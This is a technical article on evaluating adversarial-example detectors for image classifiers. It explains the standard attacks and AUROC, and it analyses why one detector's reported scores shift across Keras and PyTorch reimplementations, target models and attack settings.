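# Comparing adversarial-example detectors across reimplementations: how platform, target model and attack settings change reported AUROC

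## What an adversarial-example detector is and what an AUROC measures

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The input is typically a photograph, and the altered copy looks like the original to a person, but an image classifier puts the two in different classes. Szegedy and colleagues first reported the effect in neural networks, and Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation and a fast method for making such inputs. Classifiers that withstand them proved hard to build, and some researchers turned to the more modest aim of building adversarial-example detectors, which are procedures that identify adversarial inputs and reject them.

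Papers on detectors usually rank them by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is 1 when a detector separates adversarial inputs from ordinary ones perfectly and 0.5 when it does no better than guessing. The same detector often gets different AUROCs in different papers. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, reviewed several dozen detectors and gave their published detection rates as star ratings, because the original figures came from different classifiers, datasets and attacks. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Attack as Defense*, point to similar causes: the software platform, the attacked model and the settings of the attack. We need to know what goes into an AUROC to tell how much of a gap between two of them comes from the detectors and how much from these other conditions.

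### Target model, adversarial example, detector

The target model is the classifier that the attacker wants to fool and that the detector protects. Aldahdooh and colleagues call it the victim model. For an image x, it computes one raw score per class, the logits Z(x), turns them into probabilities with the softmax function, and outputs the class with the highest probability. An attack searches for a perturbation δ, small by some measure of distance, such that the model assigns x + δ and x to different classes. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs a particular class t.

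*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes three common ways to measure how small δ is. L0 counts the pixels that differ. L2 is the Euclidean length of δ. L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an attacker with an L∞ limit may change every pixel, but each only a little. None of the three matches human perception exactly.

By this definition, an attack that leaves the classification unchanged has not produced an adversarial example. Attack code returns an altered image either way, so researchers have to decide whether to keep the failures in the test set. Aldahdooh and colleagues count only successful examples in their detection rate. Other evaluations may not, and the difference in results can be large.

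A detector gives each input a score for how likely it is to be adversarial. The user sets a threshold, and the detector rejects any input that scores above it. Some detectors base the score on how much the model's prediction varies when parts of the network drop out at random. Others use how densely training images surround the input inside the network, local intrinsic dimensionality (roughly, how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance), or, as Zhao and colleagues do, how little effort a new attack on the input needs.

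Detectors also differ in their training data. A supervised detector learns from both clean images and adversarial examples, and an unsupervised one learns only from clean images. Zhao and colleagues built both kinds on the same raw measurement. Their supervised detector uses nearest neighbours to compare a new input with 1,000 benign and 1,000 adversarial examples. Their unsupervised detector stores only the mean and spread of the measurement on 1,000 benign images, and flags inputs whose measurement is far enough below the mean. An attack is "seen" if the designers used it to train or tune the detector, and "unseen" otherwise. Testing a detector on a seen attack measures an easier task than detecting an unseen one. Even a detector trained only on clean images has a seen attack if someone chose its parameters by looking at its results on that attack.

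In the simplest evaluations, the attacker knows the target model completely but ignores the detector. A good score here is not evidence that the detector is secure against an attacker who knows about it. Aldahdooh and colleagues note that Carlini and Wagner had earlier defeated all ten detectors they tried by writing new loss functions for the attack.

### The attacks that recur

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step. It computes the gradient of the model's training loss J with respect to the pixels, keeps only the sign, and moves every pixel by the same amount ε in the direction that raises the loss:

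x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here y is the correct class, and ε is the L∞ size of the perturbation. A value of ε means little without the scale of the pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.25 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1. They used 0.1 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, after preprocessing that left the data with a standard deviation of about 0.5. They used 0.007 on a picture from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, which matches the size of the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after the network converts the pixels. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) quotes ImageNet error rates for ε between 2 and 32, values that make sense only on a scale from 0 to 255.

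The names and formulas for FGSM and its variants also differ between papers. Dividing the gradient by its L2 length, instead of taking its sign, gives an attack of L2 size ε, which the same survey lists as "Fast Gradient L2". *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes a version with the plain gradient as the Fast Gradient Value method. "Fast gradient method", or FGM, often refers to the whole family. Carlini and Wagner write FGSM in its targeted form, with a minus sign and the loss for the target class. In the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), the printed formula for FGSM omits the sign function, so a programmer who worked from that line alone would write a different attack.

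The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats FGSM with a smaller step size α and clips the result after each step to keep the image within ε of the original. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does the same from a random starting point within that limit, and may restart several times. Both need a number of iterations and a stopping rule. The stopping rule matters for detection because an attack that stops at the first misclassification leaves the image just across the model's decision boundary, while one that uses all its iterations can push the image much deeper into the wrong class.

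The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) measures the size of a perturbation in L0, the number of pixels changed. It ranks pixels by how much changing them would raise the target class's score and lower the others, alters the highest-ranked ones, and repeats until the classification changes or the number of altered pixels reaches a limit. Carlini and Wagner distinguish two versions, one that takes gradients from the logits and one that takes them from the softmax output. JSMA's inventors switched to the softmax version when they attacked a network with a particular defence.

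DeepFool is an untargeted attack that looks for the smallest L2 change to an image that will change the model's predicted class. It treats the model as linear around the current image, computes the shortest step to the nearest class boundary under that approximation, and takes that step. It repeats this from the new point until the predicted class changes.

The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW or C&W, and in some detector papers "Opt", for optimisation-based) puts the size of the perturbation and the success of the attack into one expression and minimises the sum. In its L2 form:

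minimise ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

The constant c sets the weight of fooling the model against that of staying close to the original. In Carlini and Wagner's trial on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, while with c above 1 it always succeeded but made larger perturbations than necessary. They therefore search for the smallest c that works. In their comparison of objective functions, the search took 20 rounds of bisection with 10,000 optimisation steps in each. The confidence κ is the margin by which the target logit must exceed the largest other logit before the second term stops decreasing, so κ = 0 requires only a tie and κ = 20 requires a lead of 20. The form in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the manual of another attack library, adds κ inside the maximum and cuts off at zero. This differs from the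 original only by a constant, so the same perturbation minimises both.

Aldahdooh and colleagues print the formula correctly but describe Z as the softmax function, although their own table of notation defines it as the logits. Carlini and Wagner had already found that this substitution weakens the attack. On MNIST, with κ at zero and a randomly chosen target class, the attack succeeded on 100% of images with logits and 44% with softmax.

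FGSM, BIM and PGD fix the size of the perturbation, so the attack may fail. DeepFool and CW enlarge the perturbation until the attack succeeds, and JSMA does the same up to its pixel limit. Failed attacks are therefore mostly a problem with FGSM, BIM and PGD.

### From scores to a curve, and from the curve to an area

Suppose a detector gives four clean images the scores 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, and four adversarial images the scores 0.35, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. No threshold separates the two groups. At a threshold of 0.65, the detector catches two adversarial images and rejects no clean ones. At 0.45, it catches three and rejects one clean image. At 0.32, it catches all four but rejects two clean images.

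Each threshold gives two rates. The true-positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-adversarial inputs that it flags. The ROC curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold falls from above the highest score to below the lowest. In the example, straight lines connect (0, 0), (0, 0.5), (0.25, 0.5), (0.25, 0.75), (0.5, 0.75), (0.5, 1) and (1, 1), in that order.

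The area under this staircase is made up of four columns, one for each clean image, each 1/4 wide. A column's height is the share of adversarial images that score above that clean image, which is 2/4 for the image at 0.6, 3/4 for the one at 0.4, and 4/4 for the other two. The total area is (0.5 + 0.75 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.8125. Counting pairs gives the same figure, because there are 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of one adversarial and one clean image, the adversarial image scores higher in 2 + 3 + 4 + 4 = 13 of them, and 13/16 = 0.8125.

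The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input scores higher than a randomly chosen non-adversarial one, with ties counted as half. *Empirical AUC for evaluating probabilistic forecasts* (2015) gives this rule for ties and equates the area with an older rank statistic, the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney count divided by the number of pairs. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Hassanzad and Hajian-Tilaki (2024), in *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*, note that any order-preserving rescaling leaves the area unchanged, so detectors that score in different units can be compared. The ratio of adversarial to non-adversarial images in the test set also does not affect the AUROC, apart from sampling error.

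The AUROC depends on both the detector and the two populations of images it is tested on. The attack, the target model and the experimenter's filtering rules determine which images are in those populations.

### Attack strength

A simple model shows how strongly the populations can move the number. Let the clean scores follow a normal distribution, and let the adversarial scores follow another with the same standard deviation σ but a mean that lies d standard deviations higher. Draw one score from each. Their difference is again normal, with mean dσ and standard deviation σ√2, and the AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

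AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Austin and Steyerberg (2012) derive this formula for medical risk scores in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*. The AUROC is 0.76 when d = 1 and 0.92 when d = 2. If a larger ε doubles the shift in a detector's score from d = 1 to d = 2, the same detector will look good instead of mediocre.

The normal model is only an approximation. Austin and Steyerberg tested it on 9,298 heart-attack patients, using age to predict death within 30 days. The measured AUROC was 0.759. The formula gave 0.760 when they allowed the variance in age to differ between patients who died and those who survived, and 0.790 when they assumed it was the same.

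It does explain why gaps near the top of the scale are hard to read. A difference of 0.01 in AUROC corresponds to a shift of about 0.05 standard deviations around 0.76, but almost 0.4 between 0.98 and 0.99. Two detectors at 0.98 and 0.99 may therefore differ a good deal in how far they separate the scores, while two at 0.75 and 0.77 may hardly differ.

A stronger attack can raise d for one detector and lower it for another. A detector that responds to the trace of the perturbation should have a higher d when ε is large. The detectors of Zhao and colleagues rely on the observation that most attacks leave an image just across the decision boundary, where a new attack can easily move it back. A high κ places the image further from the boundary and weakens that signal. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could evade their detectors with such examples, though probably with visible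 distortion, and they add a second detector for large distortions. A difference in κ or ε between two papers can therefore reverse the ranking of two detectors.

### Failed attacks and noisy negatives

The AUROC is an average over pairs of one positive and one negative input. If a share p of the positives, the supposedly adversarial inputs, comes from one source and the rest from another, the overall AUROC is therefore p times the AUROC for the first source plus (1 − p) times the AUROC for the second, as long as the negatives stay the same. The same rule applies to a mix of negatives when the positives stay the same.

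Including failed attacks in the test set can lower a detector's reported AUROC even though the detector is unchanged. For example, a detector might have an AUROC of 0.95 on successful attacks, but 30% of the attacks in the test set failed. If the failed attacks score just like clean images, its AUROC on them is 0.5, and the reported figure is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.815.

Thirty per cent is a plausible assumption. Using FGSM at ε = 0.25 on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error rate of a simple softmax classifier to 99.9%, but that of a maxout network (a deeper type) only to 89.4%. If all failed attacks stay in the test set, the mixture formula implies that a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 on successful attacks would have an overall AUROC of 0.95 on the softmax classifier and 0.90 on the maxout network. When they trained a maxout network on adversarial examples, its error rate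 under the attack fell to 17.9%, which would lower the same detector's overall AUROC to 0.58.

These figures overstate the drop in AUROC if the detector can also tell failed attacks from clean images. A failed FGSM image still carries the full perturbation of size ε, so a detector that responds to the perturbation may flag it anyway. The AUROC for failed attacks is then above 0.5, and the drop is smaller. Only a separate AUROC for the failed attacks would show whether this happens.

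The mix of inputs in the negative class, those counted as non-adversarial, affects the AUROC in the same way. Some researchers add randomly noised copies of clean images to check that the detector doesn't simply react to any noise. If half the negatives are noisy, the overall AUROC is the mean of the AUROCs against clean and noisy images. A detector with 0.95 against clean images and 0.75 against noisy ones therefore scores 0.85. A second detector tested only against clean images could score 0.90 and look better, even though the first does better on clean images. Hassanzad and Hajian-Tilaki describe the same problem in medicine. The people who will take a test for Alzheimer's disease have memory problems of one sort or another, so an estimate of its false-positive rate from healthy volunteers is badly biased.

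AUROC is not linear when the clean and adversarial score distributions change together. Suppose a detector separates clean from adversarial inputs perfectly on each of two target models, but every score on the first model is higher than every score on the second. The mean of the two AUROCs is 1. If we pool the scores into a single curve, with equal numbers from each model, a quarter of the pairs compare an adversarial input from the second model with a clean input from the first. The detector ranks all of these pairs wrongly, so the pooled AUROC is 0.75.

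### High AUROC, few detections

Hassanzad and Hajian-Tilaki give a second reading of the area: it is the true-positive rate averaged over all false-positive rates from 0 to 1. Most of that range is useless in practice. Nobody would run a detector that turns away 60% of legitimate inputs, yet performance there counts as much as performance at 1%. In the equal-variance model the gap looks like this:

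| Shift d | AUROC | Caught at 10% false positives | Caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 39% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 76% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 96% | 75% |

In their main accuracy test, Zhao and colleagues set the threshold of their benign-only detectors to reject 10% of legitimate images. The operator of a busy service would probably want a much lower rate. When the threshold is set to reject 1% of legitimate images, a detector with an AUROC of 0.92 misses nearly two thirds of the attacks. If 100 inputs in 100,000 are adversarial, it catches 37 of them and raises about 1,000 false alarms.

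Detectors with identical AUROCs can also differ widely at that end of the curve. For normally distributed scores with unequal spreads, the medical-statistics paper *Comparison of Semiparametric, Parametric, and Nonparametric ROC Analysis for Continuous Diagnostic Tests* gives the whole curve as ROC(u) = Φ(a + b·Φ⁻¹(u)). Here u is the false-positive rate, a is the distance between the means in units of the adversarial spread, and b is the clean spread divided by the adversarial spread. If b changes while the AUROC stays at 0.92, the curves cross but have the same area under them. At 1% false positives, the detector catches 37% of attacks when the spreads are equal, 66% when the adversarial scores spread twice as widely as the clean ones, and 7% when the clean scores spread twice as widely as the adversarial ones.

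### The choices behind one reported number

Researchers who report, say, an AUROC of 0.95 against FGSM on CIFAR-10 have made at least seven choices along the way, and a different decision on any of them may change the figure:

- the framework, meaning the deep-learning software in which the model, the attack and the detector run;
- the target model, with its architecture, its training and its accuracy on clean images;
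- the attack code, which may be the inventors' own, a library's or a fresh reimplementation, and which may or may not round the altered image to whole pixel values;
- the attack settings: ε and the pixel scale behind it, step size, iterations, restarts, the search for c, κ, the stopping rule, and whether the attack is targeted;
- the filtering of failed attacks, and of images that the target model misclassified before anyone attacked them;
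- the negative class, clean images only or clean and noisy ones, and in what proportion;
- the training and tuning of the detector, including which attacks its designers had already used when they fixed its parameters.

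## The attack-as-defence study: one detector measured in two environments

Zhao and colleagues ran one detector, with the same parameters, in two environments that differed in most of these choices. One used the deep-learning framework Keras and the other used PyTorch. Against FGSM on CIFAR-10, the main version of the detector had an AUROC of 0.712 in the Keras environment and 0.8994 in the PyTorch one. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, its AUROC was higher in the Keras environment, at 0.9984 compared with 0.9176. Because the detector was the same, differences between the environments must have caused these changes.

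### Counting the steps of an attack

The attack-as-defence detector relies on the tendency of most attacks to leave an image just past the model's decision boundary. A clean image usually lies further from the boundary, because training has lowered the model's loss on similar images.

To check this, Zhao and colleagues first used the CLEVER score, an estimate of the smallest perturbation that would change the model's prediction. On a Keras model for MNIST, the mean score was 3.56 for clean images and between 0.0004 and 0.11 for images from each of four attacks. But computing one score took about 450 seconds for an MNIST image and 1,150 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image, far too slow for a detector. They therefore attack the input with an ordinary iterative attack and count the iterations until the prediction changes. A low count suggests the input is adversarial.

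FGSM is unsuitable for this purpose because it takes a single step on every input. Zhao and colleagues tried eight attacks from Foolbox, an attack library, on MNIST images and kept four: BIM, BIM with perturbations measured in L2, JSMA, and a decision-based attack that uses only the predicted class. They set both forms of BIM to stop as soon as the prediction changes and raised the iteration limit from 10 to 500. They chose the four using results on FGSM, BIM, JSMA and CW examples, so the attacks that produced those examples were, in a weak sense, seen attacks.

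The k-nearest-neighbour version of the detector gives an input the majority label among the 100 stored inputs with the most similar iteration counts. The z-score version, which needs only clean images, flags an input whose count is more than 1.28 standard deviations below the mean count for clean images. Both versions can combine several attacks. The AUROCs below measure how well the iteration counts separate clean from adversarial inputs before either version applies its decision rule.

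### The rivals: model mutation testing and Dissector

Zhao and colleagues compared their method with four others. Kernel density and local intrinsic dimensionality ran in Keras, while model mutation testing and Dissector ran in PyTorch. The two Keras methods detect adversarial examples by comparing an input's activations with those of other images.

Model mutation testing comes from Wang, Dong and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing*. It uses the same property as attack as defence, but moves the boundary instead of the input. Wang and colleagues make many slightly altered copies of the target model, called mutants, and keep those with at least 90% of the original's test accuracy. They make a mutant by replacing some weights with random values, shuffling the weights of some neurons, swapping neurons within a layer, or flipping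 the sign of some neurons' weights. The score of an input x is its label change rate:

ς(x) = (mutants that classify x differently from the original model) / (all mutants)

The CIFAR-10 experiment used 500 mutants, each made by flipping 0.5% of the neurons. The average label change rate was 5% for clean images, 28% for FGSM, 34% for CW, and 48% for both JSMA and DeepFool.

In operation, the detector doesn't need all 500 mutants, because it runs a sequential test. The test compares how likely the label changes so far would be if the true rate were slightly above a threshold and if it were slightly below, and stops once one likelihood is about 19 times the other. With the settings for CIFAR-10, about 15 label changes in a row are enough to flag an input, while clearing one takes about 230 mutants in a row with no label change. Clean inputs therefore take more mutants to check. Zhao and colleagues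 report averages of 67 mutants for adversarial inputs and 376 for clean ones, compared with 14 and 65 model queries for the BIM-based version of their own detector.

Dissector uses the outputs of a network's hidden layers to assess whether the network can handle an input. *DISSECTOR* (Wang, 2020) reports an average AUROC of 0.9983 on adversarial inputs and a running time of 3.3 to 5.8 milliseconds.

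### Taking the new detector to its rivals

The published AUROCs for the four rival detectors would not have been comparable. A common test bed would have required moving some of the rivals to another framework. Zhao and colleagues instead ran their own detector in both frameworks, on each rival's target models and attacks (an own-environment comparison). They kept the rivals' original code and parameters and did not adjust their own detector's parameters between environments.

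| | Keras environment | PyTorch environment |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals | kernel density, local intrinsic dimensionality | model mutation testing (MNIST, CIFAR-10), Dissector (ImageNet) |
| MNIST model, test accuracy | LeNet, 99.1% | LeNet, 98.3% |
| CIFAR-10 model, test accuracy | 12-layer convolutional network, 80.3% | GoogLeNet, 90.5% |
| ImageNet model, validation accuracy | none | ResNet101, 77.36% |
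| FGSM on MNIST | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.35 |
| FGSM on CIFAR-10 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.05 |
| BIM on MNIST | ε = 0.3, α = 0.01 | not used |
| BIM on CIFAR-10 | ε = 0.05, α = 0.005 | not used |
| JSMA on MNIST and CIFAR-10 | θ = 1, γ = 0.1 | θ = 1, γ = 0.12 |
| CW on MNIST and CIFAR-10 | κ = 0, c = 0.02 | κ = 0, c = 0.6 |
| DeepFool on MNIST and CIFAR-10 | not used | overshoot = 0.02 |
| Black-box attack on MNIST | not used | FGSM on a substitute model, ε = 0.35 |
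| Attacks on ImageNet | none | FGSM in L2 form, step 0.016; JSMA, DeepFool and CW with Foolbox defaults |

For JSMA, θ is the change to each selected pixel and γ is the largest share of pixels that the attack may alter. DeepFool's overshoot is a small extra perturbation that moves the image across the decision boundary. The black-box attack creates its examples on a second model trained to imitate the target.

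The two environments may have used different ε values for FGSM on CIFAR-10, although the table lists 0.05 for both. Wang and colleagues, who built the PyTorch environment for that dataset, supplied the adversarial images ready-made, and their own paper gives ε as 0.03. An ε of 0.03 would leave FGSM images closer to the boundary than 0.05 would, making them easier for this detector to catch.

### The AUROCs

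These are the results in the Keras environment. The four middle columns show versions of the new detector, each named after the attack whose iterations it counts.

| Dataset and attack | BIM | BIM (L2) | JSMA | Decision-based | Local intrinsic dim. | Kernel density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM | 0.9922 | 0.9883 | 0.9653 | 0.9504 | 0.9161 | 0.8267 |
| MNIST, BIM | 0.9996 | 0.9995 | 0.9986 | 0.9625 | 0.9695 | 0.9786 |
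| MNIST, JSMA | 0.9922 | 0.9914 | 0.9923 | 0.9497 | 0.9656 | 0.9855 |
| MNIST, CW | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9672 | 0.9502 | 0.9794 |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 0.7120 | 0.6474 | 0.6537 | 0.6977 | 0.7891 | 0.7015 |
| CIFAR-10, BIM | 0.8636 | 0.8610 | 0.8558 | 0.8276 | 0.8496 | 0.8255 |
| CIFAR-10, JSMA | 0.9550 | 0.9526 | 0.9459 | 0.9452 | 0.9475 | 0.8421 |
| CIFAR-10, CW | 0.9984 | 0.9988 | 0.9905 | 0.9833 | 0.9799 | 0.9217 |

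In the PyTorch environment, the rival is model mutation testing on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and Dissector on ImageNet.

| Dataset and attack | BIM | BIM (L2) | JSMA | Decision-based | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM | 0.9883 | 0.9846 | 0.9665 | 0.9595 | 0.9617 |
| MNIST, JSMA | 0.9984 | 0.9974 | 0.9971 | 0.9840 | 0.9941 |
| MNIST, DeepFool | 0.9971 | 0.9951 | 0.9918 | 0.9587 | 0.9817 |
| MNIST, CW | 0.9870 | 0.9769 | 0.9456 | 0.8672 | 0.9576 |
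| MNIST, black-box | 0.9895 | 0.9852 | 0.9746 | 0.9535 | 0.9677 |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 0.8994 | 0.8998 | 0.8808 | 0.8746 | 0.8617 |
| CIFAR-10, JSMA | 0.9890 | 0.9873 | 0.9774 | 0.9566 | 0.9682 |
| CIFAR-10, DeepFool | 0.9898 | 0.9902 | 0.9832 | 0.9769 | 0.9614 |
| CIFAR-10, CW | 0.9176 | 0.9175 | 0.8842 | 0.9004 | 0.9063 |
| ImageNet, FGSM | 0.9763 | 0.9782 | 0.9730 | 0.9625 | 0.9617 |
| ImageNet, JSMA | 0.9805 | 0.9900 | 0.9962 | 0.9937 | 0.9695 |
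| ImageNet, DeepFool | 0.9793 | 0.9892 | 0.9958 | 0.9891 | 0.9924 |
| ImageNet, CW | 0.9731 | 0.9801 | 0.9873 | 0.9924 | 0.9636 |

In 19 of the 21 rows, the BIM-based version beats every rival listed. It loses to local intrinsic dimensionality on FGSM for CIFAR-10 and to Dissector on DeepFool for ImageNet. Following one version through the table is safer than taking the best of the four in each row, because nobody would know in advance which version to use.

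Reporting the rivals' scores to four decimal places overstates how certain some of them are. Wang and colleagues report higher AUROCs for model mutation testing than Zhao and colleagues obtained when they re-ran it on the same target models. On CIFAR-10, the published and re-run scores for the sign-flipping mutants were 0.8956 and 0.8617 on FGSM, 0.9733 and 0.9682 on JSMA, 0.9740 and 0.9614 on DeepFool, and 0.9260 and 0.9063 on CW. The difference changes the ranking on CW, where the BIM-based detector's score of 0.9176 is higher than the re-run score but lower than the published one.

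Random sampling may account for part of the difference. Each evaluation in this environment uses a new random sample of 1,000 clean images, and the mutants are random too. With 1,000 images in each class, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.92 is about 0.006, by a standard approximation. A gap of 0.01 between two detectors on CW is therefore weak evidence that one is better, but sampling error of this size cannot explain a change of 0.08 or 0.19 between environments.

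Wang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues report the same kernel-density scores for CW, 0.9794 on MNIST and 0.9217 on CIFAR-10. Their kernel-density scores for FGSM and JSMA differ, in one case by 0.08. A new measurement is unlikely to match an old one to four decimals on both datasets, so Zhao and colleagues probably took the two CW scores from earlier work. If so, kernel density and their new detector were not tested on the same CW images.

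### Is the weak target model to blame?

The Keras model for CIFAR-10 classifies only 80.3% of test images correctly. To explain the 0.712 on FGSM, Zhao and colleagues suggest that attacks on clean images succeed easily on such a poor model, so the iteration counts of clean images come close to those of FGSM images. They expect a better target model, such as the one in the PyTorch environment, to reduce the problem.

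The results for FGSM and JSMA both fit this explanation. For JSMA, the AUROC rises from 0.9550 to 0.9890. On CIFAR-10, all four versions of the detector have a higher AUROC for both attacks with the PyTorch model than with the Keras model.

But clean images close to the boundary cannot be the whole explanation, because the Keras environment also gave the AUROC of 0.9984 against CW with clean images from the same source. For that score, almost every clean image must need more iterations than almost every CW image, so the clean images were still far enough from the boundary to be told apart from CW images. The FGSM images must therefore have been unusually hard to push back across the boundary.

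The CLEVER scores on the Keras CIFAR-10 model support this. The mean was 0.39 for clean images, 0.27 for FGSM, 0.033 for BIM, 0.013 for JSMA and 0.0005 for CW. FGSM moves every pixel by the full ε even if a much smaller step would have changed the prediction. If a weak model's boundaries lie close to its clean images, a step of fixed size can carry an image well past them. A weak model could hurt the detection of FGSM in two ways, by making clean images easier to attack and by putting FGSM images deeper in the wrong class. The second effect would be smaller for CW because the attack shrinks its perturbation to what is needed to change the prediction.

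Failed attacks may also have lowered the score. In the PyTorch environment, Wang and colleagues kept only successful adversarial images. For the Keras environment, Zhao and colleagues report keeping only clean images that the model classified correctly, but they do not mention removing failed attacks. Any failed FGSM images in that test set would still be on the clean side of the decision boundary, so their iteration counts would be similar to those of clean images.

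### The Carlini-Wagner result

The CW scores are hard to explain by model quality alone. A more accurate model should leave more room between clean images and the decision boundary, while the CW images should still lie just across it, so the AUROC should stay near 1. Instead, it falls from 0.9984 to 0.9176 on CIFAR-10 and from 1.0 to 0.9870 on MNIST. Both MNIST target models are LeNets with accuracies within a percentage point of each other. All four versions of the detector do worse on CW in the PyTorch environment on both datasets.

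On CIFAR-10, the CW change is less than half as large as the FGSM change in AUROC, but it is larger in terms of separation, the distance d between the mean scores of clean and adversarial images. Under the equal-variance normal model, d rises from 0.8 to 1.8 for FGSM and falls from 4.2 to 2.0 for CW. These figures are rough because iteration counts are not normally distributed, but they show that the CW result is not a minor exception.

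In the PyTorch environment, DeepFool and CW both attack the same GoogLeNet, and DeepFool, like the L2 form of CW, looks for a small L2 perturbation. The BIM-based detector scores 0.9898 on DeepFool and 0.9176 on CW, and model mutation testing scores 0.9614 and 0.9063. GoogLeNet therefore did not make small-perturbation attacks hard to detect in general. The CW images seem to lie further from the boundary than DeepFool's.

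The attack code or its settings could have caused this. The constant c, which sets the weight given to attack success relative to keeping the perturbation small, was 0.02 in Keras and 0.6 in PyTorch. The higher value would favour larger perturbations if the code used c as given, but it should matter much less if the code only started a search from c, as Carlini and Wagner do. Wang and colleagues obtained 743 successful CW images from 1,000 attempts on MNIST, whereas Carlini and Wagner reached 100% with their search. This suggests that the PyTorch environment used a limited search or none.

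Zhao and colleagues also measured how much the iteration count changes as CW images move deeper into the wrong class. When they raised the confidence κ from 0 to 8 on a CIFAR-10 model, the average number of BIM iterations needed to change the prediction again rose from 1.37 to 34.4. On MNIST it rose from 1.01 to 42.59. The listed κ is 0 in both environments, so it does not explain the gap between them, but any other difference that pushes CW images deeper into the wrong class should have a similar effect.

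Comparing the two environments still does not isolate a single cause, because the framework, target model, attack code, several attack settings and the selection of test images all changed together. The weak-model explanation is plausible for FGSM, and a difference in the attack is plausible for CW, but Zhao and colleagues did not vary the model or the attack alone.

### A third environment

The journal version, *Attack as Detection* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, March 2024), extends the method to mislabelled images and to images that trigger a backdoor planted in the model. It repeats the earlier AUROCs for adversarial examples and adds Dissector's target models for MNIST and CIFAR-10. These and the ImageNet model now form a separate environment for Dissector, also in PyTorch. Its CIFAR-10 model is a wide residual network with 96.2% test accuracy.

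Zhao and colleagues also correct a detail about the Keras environment. It contained no code for CW, so they used Foolbox's. The CW images for Dissector's models came from Foolbox too, while Wang and colleagues had used another library, CleverHans. For the BIM-based detector on CIFAR-10, this gives three points instead of two:

| | Keras environment | PyTorch, models of Wang and colleagues | PyTorch, Dissector's models |
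|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy of target model | 80.3% | 90.5% | 96.2% |
| AUROC, FGSM | 0.7120 | 0.8994 | 0.9979 |
| AUROC, JSMA | 0.9550 | 0.9890 | 0.9962 |
| AUROC, CW | 0.9984 | 0.9176 | 0.9981 |
| Source of CW code | Foolbox | CleverHans | Foolbox |

The AUROC for FGSM rises with the target model's accuracy, as the weak-model explanation predicts. However, the attack in the last column is a different form of FGSM that limits the L2 size of the perturbation, so the last increase may come from the change of attack.

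The AUROC for CW does not follow the target model's accuracy. With Foolbox's attack, it is 0.998 on both the weakest model and the strongest, one in Keras and the other in PyTorch. On MNIST it is 1.0 both times, against 0.9870 for the images from Wang and colleagues. Neither the framework nor the target model's accuracy explains this pattern well, so the attack code and its settings are the best remaining explanations. GoogLeNet could still be responsible for part of the drop on CIFAR-10, since it appears in only one of the three environments. Running Foolbox's CW on that GoogLeNet would show whether it is.

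The new results add little evidence about how the new detector ranks against Dissector. The new detector's BIM-based version scores higher than Dissector in 8 of the 12 comparisons across the three datasets. But on MNIST and CIFAR-10, seven of the eight gaps are 0.0015 or smaller, and both methods score above 0.99 in most rows.

In the journal version, Zhao and colleagues still attribute the FGSM result in Keras to a weak model, and add that the robustness of the clean images had become positively skewed, with most values low and a few much higher. They accept that their detector needs a well-trained target model, but consider this a mild restriction because developers try to train their models well anyway.

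### Merits and costs of the design

Testing each rival detector in its own environment avoids the most common objection to such comparisons, that the researchers may have reimplemented the rivals badly. Here each rival runs with its inventors' code and parameters, on models its inventors chose. If this favours any detector, it favours the rivals, and Zhao and colleagues note that it may be unfair to their own. Their detector also had to work on unfamiliar models without new tuning, which tests portability better than a single environment would have.

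The same rule means that flaws in each environment also affect the new method's results. The CIFAR-10 model's 80.3% accuracy was well below what was achievable in 2021, and results on it may not carry over to models that anyone would deploy. Gaps in the rivals' code are also a problem. Dissector came with only one attack, so even in its own environment most of the attacks came from Zhao and colleagues' choice of library and default settings. In the 2021 study they could run Dissector only on ImageNet, because its public code supported no other dataset at the time.

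The tables compare the new detector with each rival, but rivals tested in different environments can be compared with one another only indirectly, through their gaps to the new detector. This is true even when both environments use the same framework. On CW images for CIFAR-10, Dissector's AUROC is 0.9968 and model mutation testing's is 0.9063, but the BIM-based detector's AUROC rose by 0.08 between the same two environments without any change to its parameters.

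## Kernel density and local intrinsic dimensionality: one code base, different scores

The two rival detectors that Zhao and colleagues tested in the Keras environment, kernel density and local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), share a code base that other researchers had been using since 2017. Even with the same framework and most of the same code, reported AUROCs can differ. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack on MNIST, with the confidence κ set to zero, LID scored 99.24% in the paper that introduced it, 89.19% in a paper from later the same year, and 95.02% in the 2021 re-run. On CIFAR-10, the three scores are within about one percentage point of each other.

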